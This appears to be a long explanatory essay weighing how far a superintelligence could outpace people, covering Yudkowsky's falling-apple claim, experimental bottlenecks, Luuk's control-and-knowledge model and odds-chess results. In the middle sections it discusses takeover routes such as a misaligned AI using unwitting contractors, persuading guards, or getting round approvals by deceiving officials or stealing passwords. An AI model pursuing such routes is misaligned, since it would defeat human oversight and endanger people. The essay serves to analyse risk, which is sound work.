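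But steering works only if the agent can detect an error and respond before the error grows too large, with enough force to make a difference. People are also harder to steer than brooms because they can notice what is happening and resist. A machine trying to talk its way past a guard wouldn't need to predict the guard's replies if it could adjust to each reply or try a thousand guards. If it could send only one message to one guard, its inability to predict the guard would matter a great deal. Heylighen's argument is therefore strongest against long plans that allow no feedback and no second attempt.

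### The falling apple

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) illustrates his famous claim that a superintelligence could learn a great deal from very little data. It imagines a world where the average IQ is 140 and the stars start to flicker in a pattern. People receive about four million bits over roughly six weeks, then another instalment every ten years. They work out that the pattern shows objects in a universe with different physics, and eventually outwit the much slower beings who sent it.

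Yudkowsky argued that even Einstein used sensory data very inefficiently. He wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by "the third frame of a falling apple". The theory would be under direct consideration, though "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newtonian mechanics. He thought a single frame might be enough if it showed how a blade of grass bends.

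He accepted that data has limits. On average, one bit can't eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and it reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. The first limit hardly matters, since a single uncompressed 640 × 480 webcam image has about 7.4 million bits. The second is more serious, and a computational physicist who writes as titotal based a detailed 2023 reply on it. He notes that a 400-megapixel photograph taken in a dark room with the lens cap on contains hardly any more useful information than one from a toy camera.

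titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the frames would make Newton's law of gravity a leading hypothesis, and general relativity a fairly likely one. He grants that a superintelligence could learn a lot from three frames. Patterns of pixels that shift together would suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and the third frame could reveal acceleration. But too many laws would fit what it saw. The apple might fall because masses attract, because the ground exerts a constant force on everything, or because the camera is aboard an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as massive as the apple. The frames wouldn't show how its pull depends on distance either, because the Earth's gravity changes by less than one part in a million over a two-metre fall.

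A second apple could even be misleading, since the two would fall side by side instead of towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of less than 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, and a gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. In ten seconds, the attraction alone would move each apple about a nanometre. (titotal's figure is ten times smaller because he miscalculated the acceleration, but this doesn't affect his point.) Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, but he used lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

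Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. titotal cites the orbit of Mercury, which drifts by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and the slight bending of starlight near the Sun. Astronomers needed telescopes to detect these effects and, for Mercury, very long records. titotal also says that the pictures of an apple and grass in his essay were generated by computer programs that included neither Newtonian gravity nor general relativity, so images like these can come from a world where both theories are false.

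The problem can also be put in terms of probability. Evidence changes the odds between two theories according to how likely it is under each:

new odds = old odds × P(frames | Einstein) / P(frames | Newton).

For a falling apple, the two theories make almost identical predictions, so the fraction is practically 1 and the odds barely change. A defender of Yudkowsky could reply that general relativity may have had good odds to begin with, because its equations are short for anyone who already knows the geometry. If so, those odds come from the reasoner's assumptions about which laws are simple, and the apple adds very little.

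A weaker reading of the claim, which titotal mentions and sets aside, is plausible. On this reading, the superintelligence would come up with general relativity as one of many candidate theories. Bernhard Riemann developed the necessary geometry decades before Einstein used it, and a reasoner with enough computing power could list many simple theories before seeing any apples. Even the accelerating spaceship could provide a clue, since the similarity between gravity and acceleration helped lead Einstein to his theory. But having the right theory somewhere on a list is of limited use, because an engineer setting the clock on a navigation satellite, for example, needs to know which theory to apply.

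titotal adds that no real AI would be restricted to a few frames, and present systems do learn from vast amounts of human writing. A test that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed is therefore more relevant. As The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026, the idea is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

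By 1911, physicists had special relativity, Riemann's geometry, precise evidence that different materials fall at the same rate, and the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit. A system that worked out general relativity from this record would show that a machine can find a major theory when the necessary clues have already been collected, but not that it could do so without those observations. Anyone running this test would have to keep later physics out of the training data and avoid hinting at the answer, which they already know, in their questions.

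### How much room is left?

These limits rule out some imagined feats for any mind. No superintelligence could coordinate its copies faster than light, find a random 256-bit key by trying every possibility, or forecast the weather for a particular afternoon a year ahead. It also could not establish a law of nature from observations that fit many laws equally well, or win from every position, because some positions are lost even with perfect play.

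Physics and the theory of computation don't rule out most of the feats that worry people. For example, a microscopic factory resembling an alga would break no law of nature. No theorem prevents a machine from finding flaws in software or persuading many people to help it.

How far AI can surpass humans depends on the task. No program can beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, because the child can always force a draw, but chess programs are far ahead of the world champion. Genewein and colleagues think AI progress in general is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least for groups of AIs working together, because computers can be made faster, given more memory and copied exactly, and the copies can share what they learn. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines better hardware, greater spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year.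 If that growth continued for a decade, there would be enough computing power to run more copies of each AI now in use than there are people on Earth.

More computing power doesn't guarantee a matching gain in ability. Ord warns against assuming that a self-improving AI would keep improving until it reached the limits of intelligence. It might stop at the best that silicon chips, neural networks or the available training data allow, or earlier because of weaknesses in the system that started the process. Any of these stopping points could be well above human ability but still far below what physics permits.

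## How far do experiments, materials and institutions slow a faster mind?

The designer of a new microscopic machine has to test whether each part works, and those tests take time no matter how fast the designer thinks. This limit on progress is called the experimental bottleneck.

The arithmetic behind it is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help a program less if some of its steps must run one after another. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

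total speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a ten-year project consists of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for test results. Thinking a thousand times faster would cut the nine years to about three days, but the project would still take just over a year. Even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster, or twice as fast if half the original time were spent waiting.

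Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, another page of their book's online supplement, gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip to 1.2 hours, which makes it only two and a half times faster. They agree that minds a thousand times faster than ours wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times faster, but they think the waiting could be shortened too. In the ten-year project, once the thinking takes three days, halving the year of waiting would almost halve the whole project. A fast thinker would therefore have good reason to concentrate on shortening the tests.

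Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, put the question in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He suggested asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He pointed out that extra pilots don't help an air force that has run out of planes. The limits he listed include the speed of the outside world, the supply of data, unpredictability, the laws of physics and constraints from people. Like Kevin Kelly, he doubted that extra intelligence could make up for missing collider data, though he thought it might get a bigger collider built sooner.

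### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned the bottleneck into a mathematical model. Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, separates three things that discussions of superintelligence often combine:

- Intelligence (I) is skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right, compared with other agents that have the same knowledge and computing budget.
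- Knowledge (K) is what the agent can look up without running new experiments or gaining new permissions.
- Control (C) is the set of actions the agent can carry out with its current tools, permissions and physical access.

Each gets a score from 0 to 1. Luuk calls the agent's power to affect the world competence, and defines it as IKC + KC + C. The first term represents discovering something and acting on it, the second represents following a known procedure, and the third covers cases like an autocrat of ordinary ability who inherits an army.

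Since C appears in every term, the sum equals C × (1 + K + IK). With knowledge and control fixed, raising intelligence from zero to the maximum can therefore increase competence by at most half. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, and it can't serve as evidence that control matters more than intelligence, because he built that result into it. Intelligence could also matter indirectly, by helping an agent gain knowledge and control over time. Luuk deals with this in a chain of six steps:

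1. Someone builds a superintelligent agent.
2. The agent either has all the knowledge it needs or lacks some of it.
3. If it lacks some, it acquires the rest quickly or slowly.
4. It turns its knowledge into control over something dangerous, quickly or slowly.
5. Together, the knowledge and control make it competent to cause a catastrophe.
6. It misuses that competence quickly, eventually or never.

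"Quickly" means within minutes to a couple of weeks, and "slowly" means over months or years. If every step happens quickly, the result is a fast takeover. Luuk allows that a catastrophe could also come slowly or by accident. He describes three fast routes. The agent might gain access to a dangerous system that already exists, do everything in software, or invent something physical such as a new pathogen. He thinks the last route usually fails at step 3, because the experiments take too long.

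To work out how much intelligence speeds up that step, Luuk imagines an agent choosing which hypothesis to test next. A share r of the available hypotheses would lead to progress. With probability β the agent picks the best one, and otherwise it picks at random, so its chance of a productive choice is β + (1 − β)r. Every test takes the same time whoever runs it. An agent with a high value, βh, therefore makes progress faster than one with a low value, βl, by a factor of

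M = [βh + (1 − βh)r] / [βl + (1 − βl)r].

Luuk gives the superintelligent agent a β of 0.9 and the ordinary agent 0.1.

| Share of productive hypotheses (r) | Superintelligent agent's chance per test | Ordinary agent's chance per test | Speedup (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.901 | 0.109 | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 |

Intelligence helps most when good ideas are rare, but the speedup never exceeds βh/βl, which is 9 here. This ceiling depends entirely on the value chosen for the ordinary agent. Luuk also tries 0.009 and 0.0009 for that value, which raise the ceiling to 100 and 1,000. Nobody has measured β for human scientists, and it might be close to zero on a problem that has defeated everyone. We therefore can't use the formula to work out how far a real superintelligence could outpace people.

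β also can't exceed 1, so it has little room to rise above 0.9. The blog Noahpinion quotes a similar conjecture, that intelligence is a conversion ratio with an upper bound, so improving it is like making an already round ball rounder. According to the same passage, machines would still have other advantages, including greater speed and perfect recall.

### The simulation and its fixed test times

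Luuk ran 3,000 simulations of the search. Each had 100 real hypotheses, and an agent could test some of them only after confirming others. In the harder scenarios, the agent started with a tenth of the real hypotheses confirmed, and there were nine useless hypotheses for every real one. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one.

An agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 9.4 units on average to make every available discovery in the digital scenario, and 902 in the physical one. The superintelligent agent needed 10.5 and 979, while the ordinary agent needed 90.3 and 8,753. The superintelligent agent was about nine times faster than the ordinary one in both domains. The agent that always chose the best hypothesis took longer in the physical scenario mostly because Luuk chose to make physical tests 100 times slower.

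Both figures amount to about nine tests in a row. These would take nine days if each test lasted a day, which is fast by Luuk's definition, but a year and a half if each lasted two months.

Luuk also sees a dilemma for anyone who predicts a fast takeover. He argues that superior intelligence gives a large advantage only when most ideas fail, and that in physical work, slow tests can't be avoided in those cases. In an easy scenario, where most of the knowledge already existed and there were no useless hypotheses, the superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times faster than the ordinary one. Adding three useless hypotheses for every real one raised the ratio to 7.5, mainly because the ordinary agent's time rose from 22 units to 98, while the superintelligent agent's barely changed. Luuk accepts that the argument doesn't hold in software, where a search can be both difficult and fast.

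He calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". If the superintelligent agent found a way to make each physical test ten times shorter, its time would fall from 979 units to about 98, and its advantage over the ordinary agent would rise from 8.9 to 89, far above the model's ceiling of 9. The ceiling, the floor of about 900 units and the claim that physical invention prevents a fast takeover all depend on the assumption that intelligence never shortens a test. Without that assumption, intelligence would still be worth more when good ideas are rare, and an agent that started with more knowledge would still have less to find out.

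Luuk replies that a new way of testing is itself a hypothesis, so the agent would have to validate it at the old, slow pace. That is true, but the agent has to validate the method only once and then saves time on every later test. If validating a method that is ten times faster takes three old tests, or 300 units, then a project of 50 tests takes 800 units instead of 5,000. Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster and that his simulation leaves this out.

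His agents also run one test at a time, each settling one hypothesis. He argues that more informative experiments would change little, because the perfect chooser already needs close to the minimum number of tests. But that minimum would be lower if one experiment could settle three hypotheses.

Running tests in parallel makes a bigger difference. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, a superintelligent agent with one laboratory bench makes progress in 91% of rounds, while someone with 20 benches who chooses hypotheses at random does so in 88%. Where tests are cheap, money can therefore substitute for intelligence. Luuk objects that running many tests at once requires resources and permissions, which count as control, and that it doesn't help when each test depends on the result of the last.

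### Ways round a slow test

A project's waiting time is roughly the number of successive rounds of testing multiplied by the length of a round. The supplement to If Anyone Builds It suggests six ways to reduce the number of rounds or their length. People have used most of them, though the supplement doesn't give a real example for each.

Thinking harder can make some tests unnecessary. The supplement cites AI systems that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. This is a real example, but the simulations work because earlier experiments established how solid objects move. Simulations are unreliable for parts of nature that nobody has measured, and a new microscopic machine would probably involve some of those.

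The other example is general relativity. Yudkowsky and Soares say it took eight years for anyone to test the theory on new data, by photographing stars near the Sun during the eclipse of May 1919. They argue that the wait didn't slow progress, since the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. But Einstein finished the theory in late 1915, less than four years before the eclipse. The figure of eight years fits only if it is counted from his 1911 attempt, which predicted half the correct bending of starlight. So Einstein, working from the data available, first got this number wrong and later got it right without the eclipse. Luuk's counterexample is the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012.

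A quick test can sometimes replace a slow one. Engineers heat electronic parts to make them age faster, and trials of HIV drugs can measure the virus in patients' blood instead of waiting years to count deaths. But someone has to check that the quick test predicts the outcome that matters. In the 1980s, doctors gave many heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. A later trial that counted deaths found that two of these drugs more than doubled them.

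Drug companies already run many rough tests in parallel, using robots to screen hundreds of thousands of compounds. Researchers have combined several questions in one experiment since at least the 1920s, when the statistician Ronald Fisher varied several fertilisers at once across the plots of a single field and separated their effects mathematically. The supplement adds that a very fast thinker could take the time to untangle much messier data than people can.

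The supplement cites the Human Genome Project as an example of faster equipment. The project finished two years early and $300 million under its $3 billion budget, after improved methods and machines let researchers map most of the genome in the last two years. The researchers found a bottleneck and reduced it, but this saved only two years out of fifteen. Much larger gains came later, as the cost of sequencing fell by several orders of magnitude over decades. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a single bacterium that makes every drug an AI wants to test, and another that takes instructions by radio, but they give no real example of either.

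The last suggestion is to skip the test by building something that works whichever theory is true. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. In fact, a test satellite launched in 1977 carried a clock with a correction that controllers could switch on. This design let the launch go ahead despite doubts about relativity, but the engineers still tested the theory. They ran the clock uncorrected for about 20 days, found that it gained time almost exactly as Einstein's theory predicted, and then switched on the correction.

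Suppose building a microscopic factory took 30 rounds of design and testing, each lasting two weeks. Even an infinitely fast designer would need 60 weeks. If better planning cut the rounds to five, the project would take ten weeks, and if faster-growing cells also cut each round to two days, it would take ten days. We can't tell from the historical examples how many rounds would be necessary, because nobody has built such a factory.

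### How much faster could biology go?

Amodei's estimate for biology falls between the extremes. He imagines millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and 10 to 100 times faster than a person. They could design experiments and direct laboratory robots or human staff, as a senior scientist directs graduate students. He guesses they would make the important discoveries at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

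Amodei argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive most progress in biology, and that better thinking would produce more of them. The same few researchers often make several, which suggests skill more than luck. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. His main example is CRISPR, a bacterial immune system. He says biologists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

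The history of CRISPR only partly supports his argument. Researchers noticed the strange repeated sequences in 1987, but nobody knew until the 2000s that they belonged to an immune system. Francisco Mojica worked this out largely by comparing the sequences with databases of known DNA, which a faster reader might have done sooner. Other scientists then needed laboratory experiments to confirm the idea and learn how the system cuts DNA. People can also easily pick out the neglected ideas that succeeded and forget those that looked just as promising and failed.

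Amodei is open to the idea of a thousand years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about a hundred years of progress in one year, even though both would be a speedup of at least a hundredfold. His reason is that some experiments have to follow one another. A series that takes three years can't be finished in one, but many such series could run side by side over ten years.

Faster thinking may shorten some projects very little. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID vaccine within about two days of the publication of the virus's genetic sequence, and US regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, so even a perfect designer could have saved only about two days. Amodei thinks regulators could have approved such vaccines in about two months, because a treatment that works very well needs less testing to prove it. He also expects intelligence to weaken these limits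 over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. If so, the limits would slow a superintelligence most just after it appeared.

### Workers, factories and permission

Even after an experiment succeeds, using the result takes factories, materials and workers. The journalist Timothy B. Lee made this argument in *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats*, published in Understanding AI in May 2023. In 1939, he wrote, the physicist Leo Szilard realised that nuclear fission could make a powerful new bomb. Szilard couldn't build one on his own, so he drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. The project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Truman decided how to use the bomb. Lee thinks an AI with an idea for a new weapon would also need a great deal of help to build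 it, and would find it hard to keep control afterwards.

Lee doubted that an AI could inspire enough people to work for it in secret for months or years. But most of the Manhattan Project's workers didn't know what they were building, and an AI with money could likewise split a job among contractors who each see an ordinary order. However, contractors can't supply technology that doesn't yet exist, and the Manhattan Project had the backing of a government that could requisition land and silence the press.

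Lee also argues that an AI that killed everyone would have nobody left to repair its power lines and servers. That gives the AI a reason to wait, but doesn't make it unable to kill. He thought any takeover would take several decades because robots would need that long to replace those workers. If robots improve faster than he assumed, a takeover would take less time.

Milton Mueller's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*, argues more generally that it is a fallacy to assume superior calculating ability would give a machine unlimited power over physical resources and institutions. But limited power can still be dangerous, as Arbital's comparison with a supernova illustrates.

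The fullest account of how ability differs from power is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and adopting them, each of which has its own speed limits. A diagram in the essay contrasts two views of how greater capability might lead to loss of control. In *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, dkalish explains that people who expect superintelligence treat a more capable system as almost automatically more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor don't. Narayanan discussed the essay on The Ezra Klein Show in October 2026, in an episode titled *Intelligence Isn't Power*.

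Narayanan and Kapoor's later piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), argues that many limits on an AI's power "are (and should be)" outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example of a slow institution is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology. They also argue that human ability comes mainly from tools, including AI, so people would gain new abilities as AI advanced.

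The words "and should be" matter because some of these limits last only as long as people maintain them. Slow adoption also restrains only an AI that waits for customers and regulators to agree, since one that breaks into their systems can bypass it. Amodei makes a similar distinction when he says that an AI with good aims would respect legal and social constraints, and that one without good aims is a different problem. The growth rate of a cell culture, by contrast, doesn't depend on whether the AI obeys the law.

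Luuk tried to measure the effect of institutions by adding authorisation delays to the simulation. Ten of the hypotheses that most others depended on now needed approval, so testing them took 20 times as long in the digital domain and five times as long in the physical one. In the digital domain, the superintelligent agent's time rose from 10.5 units to 51.5 and the ordinary agent's from 90.3 to 146. The superintelligent agent had been 8.6 times as fast as the ordinary one and was now 2.8 times as fast. In the physical domain, it went from 8.9 times as fast to 5.5 times.

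Luuk concludes that such delays slow superintelligent agents disproportionately. That is true relative to their speed, but in the digital domain the ordinary agent lost more time, 56 units against 41, and finished last. The simulation also doesn't let any agent get round an approval by deceiving an official, stealing a password or finding a flaw in the software, though a hostile superintelligence would look for ways to do so.

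Luuk proposes designing systems so that no single failure is enough. If an action needs two people in different places and a physical key, an AI that persuades one guard still can't carry it out. He admits that no such arrangement will work if every complex system has a flaw leading to critical controls and a superintelligence can always find it. But he thinks this depends on how each system is designed and doesn't follow from the definition of superintelligence. He wants operators to put delays and physical checks back into digital systems, where experiments are fast and the bottleneck gives least protection. Companies have a commercial reason to do the opposite, because every approval step also slows the work they bought the AI to do.

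## Does general capability remove the need for case-by-case evidence?

Sceptics about superintelligence want evidence of different things. Kevin Kelly's 2017 essay in The Technium listed five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI takeover: that AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate, that we will give it a general-purpose intelligence like ours, that we can make human intelligence in silicon, that intelligence can grow without limit, and that a superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Kelly allowed that these claims might come true one day, but said no evidence supported them so far.

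In September 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport wrote of superintelligent AI that "we have no idea how to create such machines" and that we don't know whether they are possible. In that essay, *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says he thinks larger language models won't be nearly enough, and he dismisses the idea that AI will supply the missing steps by improving itself. In an earlier essay, *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport imagined a scientist lecturing a bioethics conference on how to fence in a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why anyone expected to clone a dinosaur soon.

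Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026) that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty or virtue, so comparing machines with people is pointless. He also expects self-improvement to level off. His example is a web browser, which a programmer can keep making faster but which will never fetch a page before the user asks for it.

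These writers raise three separate issues. Newport wants reasons to think that anyone can build a superintelligence. Kaplan doubts that anyone could tell whether a system had the general ability the term implies. Kelly's last assumption is about whether that ability would be enough for a particular feat.

A reader of Newport argued that a superintelligence can exist because human brains exist and work by algorithms, not magic, and running those algorithms on chips would allow huge gains in speed and scale. Another reader answered that by the same reasoning we should be able to upload a mind to a computer, and nobody is close to doing that. The first reader has a good argument that such a machine is physically possible, but the second is right that this doesn't make it feasible for today's engineers. We can work out what a superintelligence could do if someone built one without settling this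 dispute, just as an engineer can work out how strong a Tyrannosaurus fence should be without knowing whether there will ever be a Tyrannosaurus.

The Google DeepMind definition of superintelligence requires a system to outperform very large groups of experts at virtually all tasks. Testers could check this one task at a time, without a single scale of intelligence, so Kaplan's objection about measurement is weaker than it seems. Kaplan's objection to the tests themselves is stronger. A program that passes the bar exam may still be a poor lawyer, because practicing law is different from answering exam questions.

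Kelly thinks that no system could meet such a definition, since an all-purpose mind can't do everything as well as specialised ones. He points out that squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which no human could do. *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a parable about a small-town chess club, makes fun of this kind of reasoning. One character, Mr. Humman, considers the club's champion an all-rounder, and therefore "of logical necessity, master of none". A mind with fixed resources does have to trade breadth against specialised skill, but an all-rounder with more resources can beat specialists at their own speciality. An Olympic decathlete would outrun most club sprinters, though not an Olympic sprinter. A general AI could also run a specialised program when it needed one, as a person uses a calculator.

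The remaining question is whether great general ability would be enough for a misaligned AI to overthrow humanity. A Lawfare review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists this among three questions that the book doesn't settle. Proponents answer with the general-capability argument.

### Predicting a win without predicting the moves

The argument's standard example is chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart, so in any position he would guess that both would play the best move he could find himself. His belief still has content, because it leads him to expect the game to end in one of the many positions in which Kasparov has won.

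He gives a more everyday example of a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can confidently predict that the car will end up at the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. For that, he has to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough to manage it and knows the city.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the idea more precise with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Suppose an observer assigns a probability to every legal move before each turn by the chess computer Deep Blue. RandomBlue picks its moves at random using those probabilities. The observer's predictions for the next move are the same for both machines, but the observer expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one from Deep Blue is probably a good move that the observer missed.

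Yudkowsky and Soares reason in the same way when they predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. According to Adler's review of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call such predictions "easy calls", like predicting that an ice cube will melt in a glass of water.

The general-capability argument applies this reasoning to AI:

1. A superintelligence would be far better than any group of humans at nearly every cognitive task.
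2. Overcoming human defences depends mostly on cognitive tasks, such as planning, persuasion and invention.
3. In a contest that depends mostly on skill, the far more skilled side usually wins, even if nobody can predict its moves.
4. A superintelligence would not start with a handicap large enough to change the result.
5. Therefore, a superintelligence that tried to overcome human defences would probably succeed, and nobody needs to know the method beforehand.

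Premise 1 is true by definition. The others are claims about the world, and someone who accepts the point about Kasparov can still doubt them.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* thought there was nothing mysterious about Yudkowsky's examples, since a thermostat set to 20°C also produces a predictable temperature by unpredictable switching. The commenter wrote that we know from Kasparov's track record that he can beat ordinary masters, so we can predict that he will.

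Chess ratings show how much depends on that record. If two players' ratings differ by d points, the weaker player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, estimates his own rating at about 1100 and gives 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. The gap of 2,449 points gives him an expected score of about one point in 1.3 million games. Nobody needs to understand chess to do this calculation, but the ratings themselves come from the results of a great many games. There are no such results for contests between a superintelligence and humanity. A passenger whose friend had never driven before, in a city without maps, would be less sure of catching the flight.

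Premise 3 also needs a contest in which skill can make the difference. Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if both players are careful, and Arbital accepts that superhuman play may be impossible in a domain that is very simple and closed. A related page, *Rich domain*, calls a domain "rich" for us if it has too many possible strategies for us to search through and its known rules don't let us easily prove that some outcome is out of reach. The page orders its examples by richness, from noughts and crosses, through chess and Go, to the human brain, the internet and the real world. Even noughts and crosses becomes richer when people play it in a real room, because one player could bribe the other to lose.

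The real world is rich in this sense, which is a good reason not to trust a list of everything an AI might try. But richness partly reflects our own ignorance, and being unable to prove that no winning strategy exists doesn't show that there is one. Proponents therefore need a positive reason to think an AI could win, and they usually cite the history of our own species.

### Humans and other animals

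Campanella (2024), in *Which AI Risks Matter?*, describes what AI researchers call the gorilla problem. Gorillas and humans share almost 98% of their genes, but their ancestors evolved very differently, and ours developed much bigger brains. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives a version with chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky has used. Humans are somewhat like chimpanzees but substantially smarter, and they now control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees, in ways no chimpanzee could have predicted.

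Humans' rise over other animals is a real case in which greater general ability led to enormous power, by methods the other animals couldn't have imagined. But our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time a band of humans had little more power over the world than some other large animals did. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that our success comes mainly from culture, which lets each generation start with what earlier ones worked out, and that a person without this inheritance isn't impressively clever. If he is right, a bigger brain doesn't bring much power until knowledge and tools have accumulated.

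This may not help the sceptics. An AI trained on human writing starts with much of the knowledge that took us so long to build up, and it can pass on what it learns by copying itself. But our ancestors gained that knowledge partly by trying things out, and an AI would have to do some of that too to go beyond what people know.

Gorillas also never had the chance to inspect the first humans, test them or lock them up. And humans have not won every contest with less intelligent creatures. We eradicated smallpox, but only in the twentieth century, almost two hundred years after the first vaccine. We have tried for much longer to get rid of rats and have succeeded only in limited areas, such as some islands. Rats survive because they breed quickly and live in too many places, so intelligence is only part of what decides the result.

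### Chess without a queen

Premise 4 says that a superintelligence wouldn't have too great a handicap. Chess is unusually good for studying handicaps, because a strong player can give "odds" by starting without some pieces. titotal tried this in response to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles had compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought it pointless to discuss the details, because the amateur couldn't expect to win.

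titotal played Stockfish at full strength. When it started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. His method was to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces whenever he could, since an extra queen counts for more when there is little else on the board. When Stockfish started without its two bishops, he won two games out of four. When it gave up only a rook, he lost about 20 games before managing a draw, and needed about 30 more before he won. He concluded that there is always some imbalance of resources that intelligence can't overcome, and that a rogue AI might face one if people discovered it early.

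The size of that imbalance depends on the machine, though. Stockfish looks for the best move against a perfect opponent, and a program can do much better by looking for moves that people find difficult. Several developers working independently of the main Leela Chess Zero project have built bots that do this, starting from the project's engine and neural networks. According to commenters on Gillen (2025), *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, the bots train against programs that imitate human players and gained hundreds of rating points in about a year.

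Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the bots, described a particularly careful test in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Nineteen players competed for prize money at a chess club. Each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at the speed of a much shorter game. Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) reports on quick matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) quotes Kaufman's account of a slower match with another grandmaster, and the same forum thread includes results for Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead over 30 games when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight.

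| Leela's handicap | Human's time | Opponent | Score, Leela first | Leela's share of points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | 1 minute | Players with online ratings over 3000 | 363–83 | 81% | Blass |
| Queen for a knight | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | Jeffery Xiong, who won the prize | 14–20 | 41% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 | 75% | Leela Chess Zero |
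| Rook | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Hikaru Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 | 68% | Kaufman |
| Rook | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | Club players to International Masters | 22–9 | 71% | Leela Chess Zero |
| Knight | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | Fabiano Caruana | 8.5–0.5 | 94% | Blass |
| Knight | Classical (slow) | Joel Benjamin | 3.5–4.5 | 44% | Blass |

These results weaken arguments that rely on titotal's extra-queen example. Kaufman wrote that by December 2025, a person needed to be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even in quick games against Leela when it played without its queen. That handicap let an amateur easily beat one superhuman program, but it wasn't enough for most players against a program designed to play with it.

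Leela's games also show how much time helps the weaker side. With a few minutes on the clock, Leela beat the world's best players while playing without a rook. In the slow games in Jerusalem, it played at a level about 600 rating points lower. By the rating formula, a 600-point drop would reduce a player's expected score from half a point per game to about 0.03. The true effect is probably smaller, because Leela did relatively better against the stronger players in Jerusalem. The difference is about 500 points if only the slow games against those players are counted. Kaufman estimates that in slow games an International Master rated about 2400 would have an even chance against Leela without a rook, as would a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 against Leela without a knight.

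Results from open online play probably overstate the bots' strength. Gillen suspects that people often stop once they start winning, and that they copy Leela's fast pace and so play worse than usual. The Jerusalem tournament largely avoided the first problem because the organisers arranged the games. Its players were mostly aged 12 to 23 and probably stronger than their official ratings, which would make Leela's result there even more impressive.

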